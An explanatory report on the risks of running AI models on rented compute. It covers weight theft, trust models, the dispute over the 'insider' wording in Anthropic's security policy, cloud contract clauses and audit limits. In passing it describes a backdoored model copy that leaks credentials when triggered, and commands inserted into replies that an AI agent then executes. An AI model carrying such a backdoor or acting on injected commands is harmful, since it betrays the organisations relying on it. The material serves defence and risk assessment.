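# Trusting outsourced compute: contracts, attested hardware and verifiable computation

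## What a customer exposes when a computation runs on someone else's machines

Outsourced computing, commonly known as cloud computing, is when one organisation runs its programs and data on machines that belong to another. The company that owns or operates the machines is the provider, and the party that pays for the computation is the customer. Artificial intelligence depends heavily on outsourced computing because large models need specialised processors (GPUs) that are expensive and scarce. Many organisations therefore rent GPUs or buy access to a model that somebody else runs. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running a trained model to get an output from an input is called inference.

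When a customer sends work to a provider, somebody may read the data or the weights, and the machine may run a different computation from the one the customer ordered. Customers have traditionally dealt with both risks by choosing a reputable provider and signing a contract. Hardware makers and cryptographers now also offer technical evidence, whose value depends on what the customer exposes and to whom.

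### Why encryption on disk and on the network is not enough

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body that promotes hardware protection for cloud workloads, distinguishes between data in transit over a network, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states.

When a hospital sends a patient's notes to a language model in a rented data centre, the notes cross the internet encrypted. The server has to decrypt them because the model does arithmetic on numbers that represent the words, and arithmetic on ordinary ciphertext gives meaningless results. The readable notes then sit in the server's main memory and, while the model processes them, in the GPU's memory. The model's weights are also stored encrypted on disk, but the server decrypts them when it loads the model, and they stay readable in memory for as long as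 the service runs.

Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the disk, and network encryption protects it if someone taps the cable. Neither protects it from a person who controls the running machine, and in a cloud that person usually works for the provider. A hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, and so can an administrator with full rights over it. NVIDIA, which sells hardware meant to prevent this exposure, calls the period when data is decrypted "a critical exposure window" in *Confidential Computing for AI*. Attoresi's *Confidential computing*, an explainer for the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the same account of data "processed in clear text" in the cloud.

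Other customers of the same provider can sometimes gain access too. Between April and July 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 25 of the smaller companies that rent out GPUs, using only flaws that were already public, some of them more than three years old (*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, 2026). On some systems they could see information about other customers, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. On one, they showed that a customer could run code inside another customer's space, using a second account of their own as the target. A business that sells inference on open models to the public was renting space on that system. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so. These cases don't establish how common such flaws are, but they show that people other than the provider may be able to read a customer's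 data.

### The parties and their reasons for distrust

The data owner supplies the input, the model owner supplies the weights, the infrastructure provider runs the machines, and the chip maker designs the processors. One company may hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that adapts a public model with its own files owns both the data and the resulting weights.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what each party fears from the others. The model owner fears that the provider's administrators will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the provider will look at the data during the computation, and that the model owner will keep or misuse it. The provider fears that a customer's program may contain malicious code that tries to break out and take over the host. *Tyche* (2025), a research design for isolating programs in the cloud,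 also assumes that the user, model owner and provider don't trust one another.

"The provider" also covers people with different motives. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the rogue administrator or neighbouring customer, who wants to steal data and weights or sabotage the service, from the provider acting as a company. The company doesn't want to sabotage anything, but it might compress a model without telling anyone because the compressed version costs less to run, or train another model on customers' data. Background checks on staff help against a rogue administrator but don't stop management from making such decisions.

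NVIDIA, itself a chip maker, leaves the chip maker out of its list of distrustful parties. Attoresi argues that once a customer relies on hardware protection, the manufacturer becomes "the originating source of trust", because every guarantee depends on firmware it supplies. The customer and the provider therefore have grounds to worry about design flaws, tampering in the supply chain, and how the manufacturer handles its secret keys. The chip maker, for its part, cannot count on providers to configure its products safely. Nanos and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA network cards that contain a small computer of their own and by default trust whoever administers the host machine. In a GPU cloud that administrator is often the customer, since many providers hand over whole machines with full rights, so the cards end up trusting the party the provider wants to fence off.

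### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised reads the data or the weights. Integrity means that the machines run the computation the customer ordered, on the data the customer sent. Attoresi divides integrity into data integrity and code integrity.

Confidentiality and correctness can fail independently. A provider could copy every patient record it processes and still return the right answers. Another could never look at a prompt but secretly run a cheaper model than the one on the invoice. A copied record leaves no trace in anything the customer receives, while a wrong answer does reach the customer, who may have no way to recognise it as wrong.

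Most protective techniques either hide the customer's input or prove which model ran, but not both. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes this distinction for cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption (computing directly on encrypted data) and multi-party computation (splitting a computation among machines so that none of them sees the whole input) hide the input but give an outside auditor no evidence of which model ran. Wang's system produces zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights to the person checking. However, the provider still reads the prompt in full.

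Designs that combine techniques can have the same gap, though less obviously. In *SpliTEE* (2026), part of a language model runs in a protected environment (usually called a trusted execution environment), a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. The rest runs on an ordinary GPU. The design is meant to hide the prompt from the provider, who can see everything on that GPU. It assumes that the GPU computes correctly, so it doesn't protect a customer against a provider who swaps the model. Running the whole computation in a protected environment is meant to provide both privacy and correctness, which explains much of the commercial appeal of that approach.

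Availability falls outside both. A provider can always switch the machine off, and NVIDIA says plainly that its architecture does not prevent this.

### What a trust model is

NIST, the American standards institute, gives several definitions of trust, including the confidence one element has that another "will behave as expected". A system's trust model identifies the parties and components that must behave correctly for a protection to hold, and a good one also lists the attacks that the designers have excluded.

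*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system with a client who has a private input, a cloud operator, and the owner of a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a public base model). The client must not be able to read the adapter, and the adapter's owner must not be able to read the client's inputs or outputs. The base model need not be secret, but it must be the one both sides approved. These protections require the parties to trust the isolation built into Intel's TDX processors, the keys behind Intel's attestation (the processor's signed report of what it is running), and an agreed set of software, from the firmware up to the inference program. The protections do not cover side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), denial of service, or attempts to reconstruct the adapter by asking the model many questions.

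Whether each exclusion matters depends on the case. An owner who plans to sell open access to a valuable adapter should worry that users could reconstruct it by asking it questions, but a hospital that uses only public weights can ignore this risk.

The most important assumption in a trust model is how the provider will behave, and this assumption varies widely. An "honest-but-curious" provider carries out the computation faithfully but reads whatever it can. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes this kind of provider on economic grounds, arguing that detected tampering would destroy the customer trust the business depends on. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only tampering that somebody would detect. Wang instead assumes a provider that may swap the model, invent outputs and forge proofs. A protection built for the curious provider can fail completely against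 the malicious one, so calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the trust model.

### Hash, signature and commitment

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every technical protection.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore an easy way to check that two copies of a model, each perhaps hundreds of gigabytes, are identical.

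The signer of a file uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the file's hash, and anybody with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The signature establishes the file's origin but not its quality. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check signatures before they test how a downloaded model behaves, since testing cannot establish which file they have. The same article describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of a public Alibaba model, which then leaked a project's credentials when triggered. Such a copy would fail a check against Alibaba's signature but pass one against the signature of whoever repackaged it.

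A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The lecture notes *Commitment Schemes* (2010) give the simplest construction. The publisher commits to a message *m* by publishing *c = h(m)*, where *h* is a hash function, and opens the commitment later by revealing *m*, so that anybody can check that *h(m) = c*. The commitment is binding because the publisher cannot find a different message with the same hash. It hides *m* only when *m* is hard to guess. If *m* is "yes" or "no", anyone can find it by hashing both words. The usual remedy is to hash a random number along with the message. The weights of a large model have far too many possible values to guess.

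In Wang's scheme, the provider commits to a model by hashing its weights in pieces, then hashing the hashes together until one value remains, called a Merkle root. The provider can later prove statements about a single layer against that root. The commitment alone establishes only which weights the provider has named. Showing that the machine used them for a customer's request takes either special hardware or a proof.

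### Three kinds of assurance

A customer who accepts a promise must trust that the provider will keep its word, or that a court can remedy the damage if it does not. A customer who requires attested hardware must trust that the chip maker built the processor properly and guarded its keys, and that the software named in the processor's report is sound. A customer who asks for mathematical evidence, either a proof or a statistical test of sampled results, must trust that the assumptions behind the mathematics hold and that the checking program is correct.

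Real arrangements mix these. A customer who uses attested hardware still needs a contract for the day the provider turns the machine off.

### Three customers

A hospital that sends patient records to an open-weight model hosted by a provider exposes the records, but it has no secret weights to protect because the developer has published them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical accident victim whose insurer processes the claim with a cloud model. Some weeks later, the victim finds that a public chatbot will recite their address, social security number and medical history. This could happen if someone trained another model on the stolen data, because outsiders may be able to extract training data with ordinary questions. The hospital could also receive answers from an altered copy of the model. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, as Help Net Security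 reports, that compressing or further training a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks, so a few trial questions would probably not reveal the change. The hospital can, however, use a public hash to specify the exact model it wants. If it trains the model further on its own records, the new weights may contain patient data and would then need to be kept secret too.

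The developer places secret weights in a rented data centre, which is now common at the largest scale. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, on top of agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* notes that Colossus 1 is intended mainly for SpaceX's own model, Grok. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November more than half of SpaceX's income came from renting compute to those two companies, which gives SpaceX a strong commercial reason not to misuse its access.

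A developer that runs its model on someone else's machines could have the whole model stolen in a single copy, and unlike a leaked password, weights cannot be changed afterwards without training a new model. Someone could also sabotage the model, for instance by altering the weights slightly to make its answers worse. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading laboratories rent "bare metal", meaning whole physical machines without a hypervisor run by the provider, and generally limit the operator to read-only access. This reduces the exposure considerably, but the machines are still in a building the developer does not control.

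The firm buys answers from a named closed model through an API, an interface its programs use to send requests and receive replies. It exposes its prompts, which may hold contracts, source code or customer files, possibly to more companies than it knows. Anthropic says the SpaceX capacity will serve Claude subscribers directly, so a subscriber's request may run in a building whose owner has no contract with that subscriber. A firm that buys through an API can be in the same position.

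The firm may also not get what it paid for. Wang lists ways a seller could cheat it: substituting a cheaper model, compressing the advertised one, or returning a stored answer to an earlier question. A firm that tested one model before trusting it with insurance claims would then have no test results for the replacement. Nanos and colleagues point out that if the firm lets an AI agent act on the replies, an intruder in the seller's systems could insert commands into a reply and run them on the firm's own computers. The firm has fewer ways to check than the hospital, because the weights are secret and it can neither hash them nor run the model itself. Chrapek and colleagues say that providers do alter models without consent, though they cite only one earlier study.

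## Deciding whether the provider itself is an adversary

Before choosing a protection, a customer needs to decide whom it has to stop. The customer first lists everyone on the provider's side who could reach the data or weights, then marks each as in scope (the protection must hold against them) or out of scope (the customer accepts the risk or relies on a promise). The list needs separate entries for these people, not a single entry for "the provider", because a contract deters some of them much better than others.

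### Who could reach the data or weights

Administrators can read a server's memory remotely. A careful provider logs each access, requires a second person's approval, and dismisses or prosecutes offenders. These measures work reasonably well against one dishonest person.

Data-centre staff, such as technicians, guards and contractors, have physical access to the machines but may not be able to log in to them. They could pull out a disk, replace a part, or connect a device that records data passing through memory.

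Executives seldom have either kind of access themselves, but they can order people who have it to work together. They also control the logs, cameras and guards that would catch a technician acting alone.

An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials gets the same access as the administrator but, having signed no contract, isn't deterred by the threat of dismissal or a breach-of-contract claim. The customer may still recover damages from the provider for letting the intruder in.

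A state can order a provider to hand over data, and in some cases forbid it from telling the customer. The state can also bribe or threaten one of the provider's employees. A contract does not let a provider refuse a lawful order, so a customer who worries about a particular government has to ask whether that government has power over the provider.

For each entry, the customer needs to know what access the person starts with, what they would gain, how likely they are to be caught, and whether punishment would deter them. An administrator who sells patient records risks losing their career for a modest sum. If the provider is a rival company, its managers might gain far more from stealing model weights, and they would also run the investigation.

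### RAND's five security levels

The most common scale for the strength of attackers comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers by their "operational capacity" and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. A system at a given level should probably stop most attacks by the group named there:

- SL1: amateurs.
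- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy targets and put only moderate effort into any one of them.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a company's own employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which are mostly state agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each group of attackers, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

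A rogue administrator belongs at SL3 and a state at SL4 or SL5. The provider's own management is harder to place, because the scale ranks attackers mainly by skill and resources, and management already controls the building. Oliver Habryka, whose dispute with Anthropic is covered next, estimated that a "mildly sophisticated" security team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights from a typical rack. He had not tested this, but if he is right, a moderately skilled team with the provider's help could succeed where a far better team would fail from outside. A customer who asks a supplier for "SL4" should therefore also ask whether the supplier counted the company that owns the machines among the attackers.

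Anthropic has since adopted the scale in its safety policy, first as guidance to follow where appropriate and later as a named target for the whole industry. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The report lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five "insight security levels". RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it helps an organisation assess its protection without telling it which level to reach. Know-how is harder to guard than weights, since a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

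### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary public policy on catastrophic risks from its models. It uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a separate scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's levels. ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could, among other dangers, seriously help someone with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

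In version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect the same month, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks using previously unknown flaws.

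A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones, which it defined as people who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights". It had added this exclusion in version 2.2, whereas the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

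Anthropic reasoned in the change log that the weapons threat it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not change the risk much.

The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so the standard covered a partner's data centres. But the policy did not state whether an "insider" could work for another company, so it was unclear whether the people working in those data centres counted as insiders.

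### Habryka's argument

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) there in November 2025. He argued that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exemption for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He inferred from the regions where customers could use Claude that all three companies held the model's weights in many ordinary data centres.

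Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft, the company's team would have "virtually unlimited physical access" to the machines and could alter the access logs or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs there, or that it could confirm where its servers were. He thought a competent team with that kind of access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited an Anthropic paper describing the hardware protections such an attack would have to defeat, most of which were not yet standard in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy.

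The argument has two weaknesses. Habryka did not know how Anthropic's partners had configured the machines, and nobody in the discussion demonstrated an attack. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think attempting the theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise it did not appear to be keeping, though he did not consider its choice especially reckless.

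The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more in market value if caught than it could gain from the theft. He added that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and that executives would go to prison. Habryka answered with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud for what he considered a smaller gain.

Habryka also gave a numerical example, in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes this ten percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is then about 3% of the company's value (30% × 10%). The theft would pay off financially if discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value, since a 10% chance of losing 30% is also an expected loss of 3%. Habryka invented these figures to show that the bet could become attractive, and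 he agreed that it did not look attractive yet. The calculation leaves out the executives' personal risk of prison. A contract changes it little, because the damages for breach would be small compared with the other consequences.

### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with its senior executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. This reply implies that the policy never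 required Anthropic's protections to stop a provider's executives, though a reader of Clinton's public note might conclude that they would.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee whom Nevo and colleagues thank for his help with the RAND report, told Habryka explicitly that the attack Habryka described was out of scope, and that this was a separate point from Clinton's. He said he knew of no teams at these companies whose job was to steal from partners. He also read "insider" to include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, as closer to his reading.

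Karnofsky thought the category made sense for security reasons. People with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company already has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. At the current level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, so the important thing was to stop most opportunistic thieves. He thought theft by a cloud company would not add much to that danger, though it could with more capable models.

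Habryka replied that he had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some security background, and that all of them took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which includes many more people, since a data-centre manager can reach the machines without permission to open the files.

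Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the other wording. Under the footnote as written, a technician with standing access to the servers counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope. If Karnofsky's meaning applies, the technician is in scope and Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky confirmed that he counted such people as in scope. He said his impression was that Anthropic met the standard, but added that the judgement was not his and that he did not know all the details. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic met the standard.

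Another commenter defended the providers. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The commenter added that being near a server doesn't give someone access to what is on it. Habryka accepted that nobody could simply walk up and take the weights, but replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The Nitro design therefore mainly addresses the risk from administrators, and the disagreement remained about executives who could send a team to open the machines.

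The text supports Habryka's reading of the word. Anthropic defined it in terms of "internal employees" and justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Usage elsewhere is less clear. One commenter found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" in the RAND report, which leaves room for others, although the report almost always mentions only employees. In any case, under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) decided what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next version.

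The discussion did not settle whether a provider could actually have taken the weights. Habryka had only general knowledge of data centres, and Clinton could not publish details that might have answered him.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Habryka suggested an explicit exemption for major compute providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a clear definition of "insider", and Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision. The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.0, took effect in February 2026 and makes none of Habryka's changes. It drops the list of attackers and the definitions of insider risk, and does not explain how the company regards the staff of its compute providers.

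The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. For the same models, it recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft and argue convincingly that stealing weights won't make individuals and relatively small teams much more dangerous. That threat is close to the one Karnofsky had described, and it hardly involves a cloud company's management.

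Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two higher thresholds: models that could help expert teams create weapons that kill far more people than past catastrophes, and models that could greatly speed up AI research itself. For the research threshold, it also recommends that developers guard against insiders with the highest level of access, including their own chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April that it had launched them (Anthropic, 2026).

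Anthropic writes in the recommendations that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". By that reasoning, if such a regime covered both Anthropic and SpaceX, which hosts its compute and competes with it, Anthropic could leave SpaceX off its list of adversaries and rely on a rule that binds both companies instead of a technical barrier.

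The later revisions in Anthropic's log, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, deal with other matters, such as the threshold for novel weapons and the external review of its risk reports. The company may leave details out of the published risk reports to protect its contracts and trade secrets, so outsiders may not learn how it protects its weights at a particular provider. Anthropic now also covers weight protection in a separate document that it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, while the scaling policy remains voluntary.

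### When a contract is enough

The dispute was over one word because its meaning determines what kind of protection a customer needs. A customer that counts the provider's staff as insiders and puts insiders out of scope relies on the contract and on whatever controls the provider runs. This can be reasonable, because a large cloud company has a lot to lose from a proven theft and most customers' data is worth little to its management.

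If the customer instead counts the provider's management as a possible thief, a contract cannot be the main protection, because the attacker is the party that signed it. A customer who discovers the theft may win compensation by suing, but the thief will still have the weights. The customer needs a barrier that holds even when the provider's management tries to get past it. Anthropic's design for protected inference, which keeps the weights encrypted whenever they are outside a protected environment, is an attempt at such a barrier.

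A useful definition of "insider" states whose employees it covers and whether it depends on access to the machines or on permission to read the weights. A commenter on Habryka's post quoted an objection to the 2025 exclusion, that criminals typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. A customer who leaves insiders out of scope because they are vetted and can be sued may also be leaving out criminals who steal their passwords, though neither reason applies to the criminals. The definition should therefore cover only the insider, so that anyone else who uses the insider's access stays in scope. The agreement should also name someone other than the party that made the promise to decide doubtful cases.

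For the hospital with an open-weight model, the likely adversaries are a rogue administrator and an intruder. It may decide that the provider's management has little reason to steal patient records, rely on the contract for that risk, and look for technical protection against the other two. The developer with secret weights can rely less on the contract, especially if the provider also builds models, because management then has the most to gain. The developer also has to ask which governments could compel the provider.

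A firm that buys answers through an API cannot make these decisions for machines that its seller rents. It can ask the seller, as Habryka asked Clinton, whether the protection would hold if senior executives at the hosting company wanted it to fail. If the seller replies that those executives are out of scope, the firm is probably relying on whatever the host has promised the seller.

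## Protecting data and weights by contract

Most cloud customers accept the provider's published terms without negotiating when they open an account. Those terms determine what the provider may do with their data and what it owes them if it breaks a promise.

The published terms of two large clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, and one specialist, the GPU rental company CoreWeave, show the usual range. AWS has a general customer agreement (AWS, 2026), which it last changed in June, and much longer *Service Terms* (AWS, 2026), which add conditions for each product. Google Cloud's main text on customers' data is its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) cover its services in general, and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) adds rules for personal data.

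Anything a salesperson promises outside these documents probably isn't binding. The AWS agreement replaces all earlier statements, written or spoken, and excludes answers to a customer's questionnaire or request for proposals. A customer who wants to rely on AWS's answers to a security questionnaire therefore has to get them into a signed amendment.

### Permitted use and staff access

AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Google may process data to provide, secure and monitor its services, and its staff and contractors may see the data only as far as the customer's instructions strictly require. CoreWeave takes a licence to host, copy and distribute the data solely to provide its services.

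All three wordings forbid administrators from selling patient records and managers from training a rival model on them. CoreWeave's is the loosest about ordinary access. The company reserves the right to read, preserve and disclose any information when it reasonably believes this is necessary to enforce its terms, fix a security or technical problem, answer a support request, or protect its own staff and property. Its general terms don't oblige it to tell the customer afterwards.

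AWS puts some exceptions in its product terms. Customers who use the machine-learning features of CloudWatch, its monitoring service, "agree and instruct" that AWS may store the content those features process and use it to improve them, if necessary in another region. Similar wording covers Fraud Detector, Security Lake and several other products. Customers can opt out, but only if they know the clause exists. A hospital whose inference server writes prompts into its logs could lose control of patient notes this way without anyone breaching a contract.

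AWS promises not to use a customer's content to compete with the customer's products, which is unusually helpful to a developer of secret weights. Amazon builds its own models, and this promise would cover the kind of theft Habryka described.

A firm that buys answers through an API needs the same protections in its contract with the model's seller. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, bar Anthropic from training models on what customers send or on the replies they get. A ban on training doesn't limit how long the seller keeps the text or who may read it, so the firm needs separate clauses on both.

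### Amazon's promise about running machines

AWS goes further for virtual machines on its Nitro servers, the design that a commenter cited against Habryka. Its *Service Terms* state that AWS staff have no access to customers' content on these machines or on encrypted disks attached to them, and no technical means to read, copy or change it. AWS staff do use administrative interfaces to operate the servers, and AWS says it requires authorisation for that use and always logs it.

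AWS adds in its technical documentation that nobody can log in to a Nitro host. According to AWS, the claims NCC Group examined in its review of the design included that the servers run only tested and signed software and that no employee can put code on them directly. AWS then wrote the restriction into its terms for all customers, according to *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, an announcement reprinted in Global Security Mag.

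This clause is much better than a promise of good behaviour because a customer can compare it with the design and with NCC's findings. It protects less well against AWS's management than against an administrator, because management decides what software AWS signs and installs. In the clause, AWS describes its current system but doesn't promise that future versions will work the same way. AWS can also change the agreement and the policies it incorporates by posting new text on its website. The clause doesn't mention physical attacks on the hardware or cover data in AWS services that run outside the customer's own machines.

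The clause sets no remedy either. The general agreement disclaims any warranty that content will be secure, but the *Service Terms* prevail where the two documents conflict, so a customer could argue that the Nitro promise holds despite the disclaimer. The liability limits in the general agreement would still apply.

### Copies, subcontractors and locations

When a customer deletes data, Google and CoreWeave each allow themselves up to 180 days to remove it from their systems. At the end of a contract they add a recovery period of up to 30 days, for a total of up to 210 days. If a developer's contract ends on 31 December, a copy of its weights could lawfully remain on the provider's systems until late July. Google treats the end of the contract as an instruction to delete, but a CoreWeave customer must give that instruction. AWS promises to delete content after a customer closes its account,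 in accordance with the technical documentation for each service.

The providers also use subcontractors. Google's customers authorise its current subcontractors and give general authorisation for future ones. Google must require each of them, by written contract, to use the data only for the subcontracted work. CoreWeave gives 30 days' notice of a new subcontractor that will handle personal data, and the customer has 15 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, either may end the affected service. CoreWeave stays responsible for what its subcontractors do, so the customer doesn't have to pursue a company it has never dealt with.

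AWS lets the customer choose a region and promises not to move content out of it unless the law requires it to, though some of its generative AI features may send content to another region for inference. Google may process data in any country where it or a subcontractor has facilities, unless it has made a specific commitment for the service. A customer worried about a particular government should therefore check the terms of the exact service it plans to use.

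Some of these documents do not cover weights. CoreWeave's addendum protects only personal data, and a model's weights usually don't count as personal data. Under the general terms, CoreWeave "is not and will not in any way be liable for Customer Data". Its large customers get better terms. One negotiated agreement defines the protected data as any files or materials that the customer uploads, creates or stores in CoreWeave's environment, which clearly includes weights. The agreement between CoreWeave and Meta has its own exhibit of security standards. A smaller developer should at least ask for the broader definition, since granting it places little burden on the provider.

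### What European law requires in these contracts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the cloud provider is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them. The processor must agree to:

- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise;
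- bind everybody who handles the data to confidentiality;
- take appropriate security measures;
- hire subcontractors only with the controller's authorisation, impose the same duties on them, and answer for their failures;
- help the controller respond to requests from the people concerned and meet its own duties on security and breaches;
- delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses;
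- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits, including inspections.

Many clauses in the published terms exist because of this list. Google's addendum follows it closely, and CoreWeave tells customers to notify it if their data protection law requires such a contract.

Article 28 of the GDPR sets no minimum for damages and doesn't prescribe particular technology. It also doesn't protect a developer's weights if they contain no personal data. But the hospital should assume that the GDPR covers a fine-tuned model that can reproduce patient records.

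Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to contracts for computing services made by banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, whether or not personal data is involved. Under Article 30, every such contract must name the countries where the provider will supply the service and keep the data, and must require advance notice of any change. It must also provide for the return of data in an accessible format if the provider goes bankrupt or the contract ends, and require the provider to help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price set beforehand.

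The requirements are stricter when the service supports a "critical or important" function, which for a bank might include payments. The contract must then give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and require the provider to take part in the bank's advanced penetration tests. It must also require the provider to continue the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

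These duties conflict with some standard terms. Customers of Amazon's virtual machines waive any right of physical access to its servers. A bank that runs a critical function there needs an addendum that restores the right, and DORA gives it a strong argument for one. A hospital or an AI developer outside the financial sector can ask for the same clauses but has no such law to support the request.

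### What an audit report tests and how old it is

Customers with a right to inspect a data centre rarely use it. Google allows customer audits only where privacy law requires them. The two sides must first agree on the date, scope and duration. Google may charge for its costs and may object to an auditor who is unqualified or a competitor. CoreWeave's addendum offers certificates, summaries of audit reports and written answers to questions, at most once a year. CoreWeave also attaches the EU's standard clauses to the addendum, and customers whose transfers fall under those clauses have the inspection right they contain.

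Most customers instead read a report by an auditor hired by the provider. Google promises to stay certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and to renew its SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports every year. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a provider's controls, such as how the provider approves and withdraws staff access. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A SOC 3 report is a short version of the SOC 2 report for the public.

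The auditor in a Type 2 examination usually tests samples. For instance, the auditor might pick a few dozen of several thousand staff access approvals and check that the right manager signed each one. This can uncover carelessness, but it is a weak check on dishonesty because the provider's management writes the description of the system and supplies the records from which the auditor draws the sample. If an executive ordered a secret copy of a customer's weights, those records would not include a request for it.

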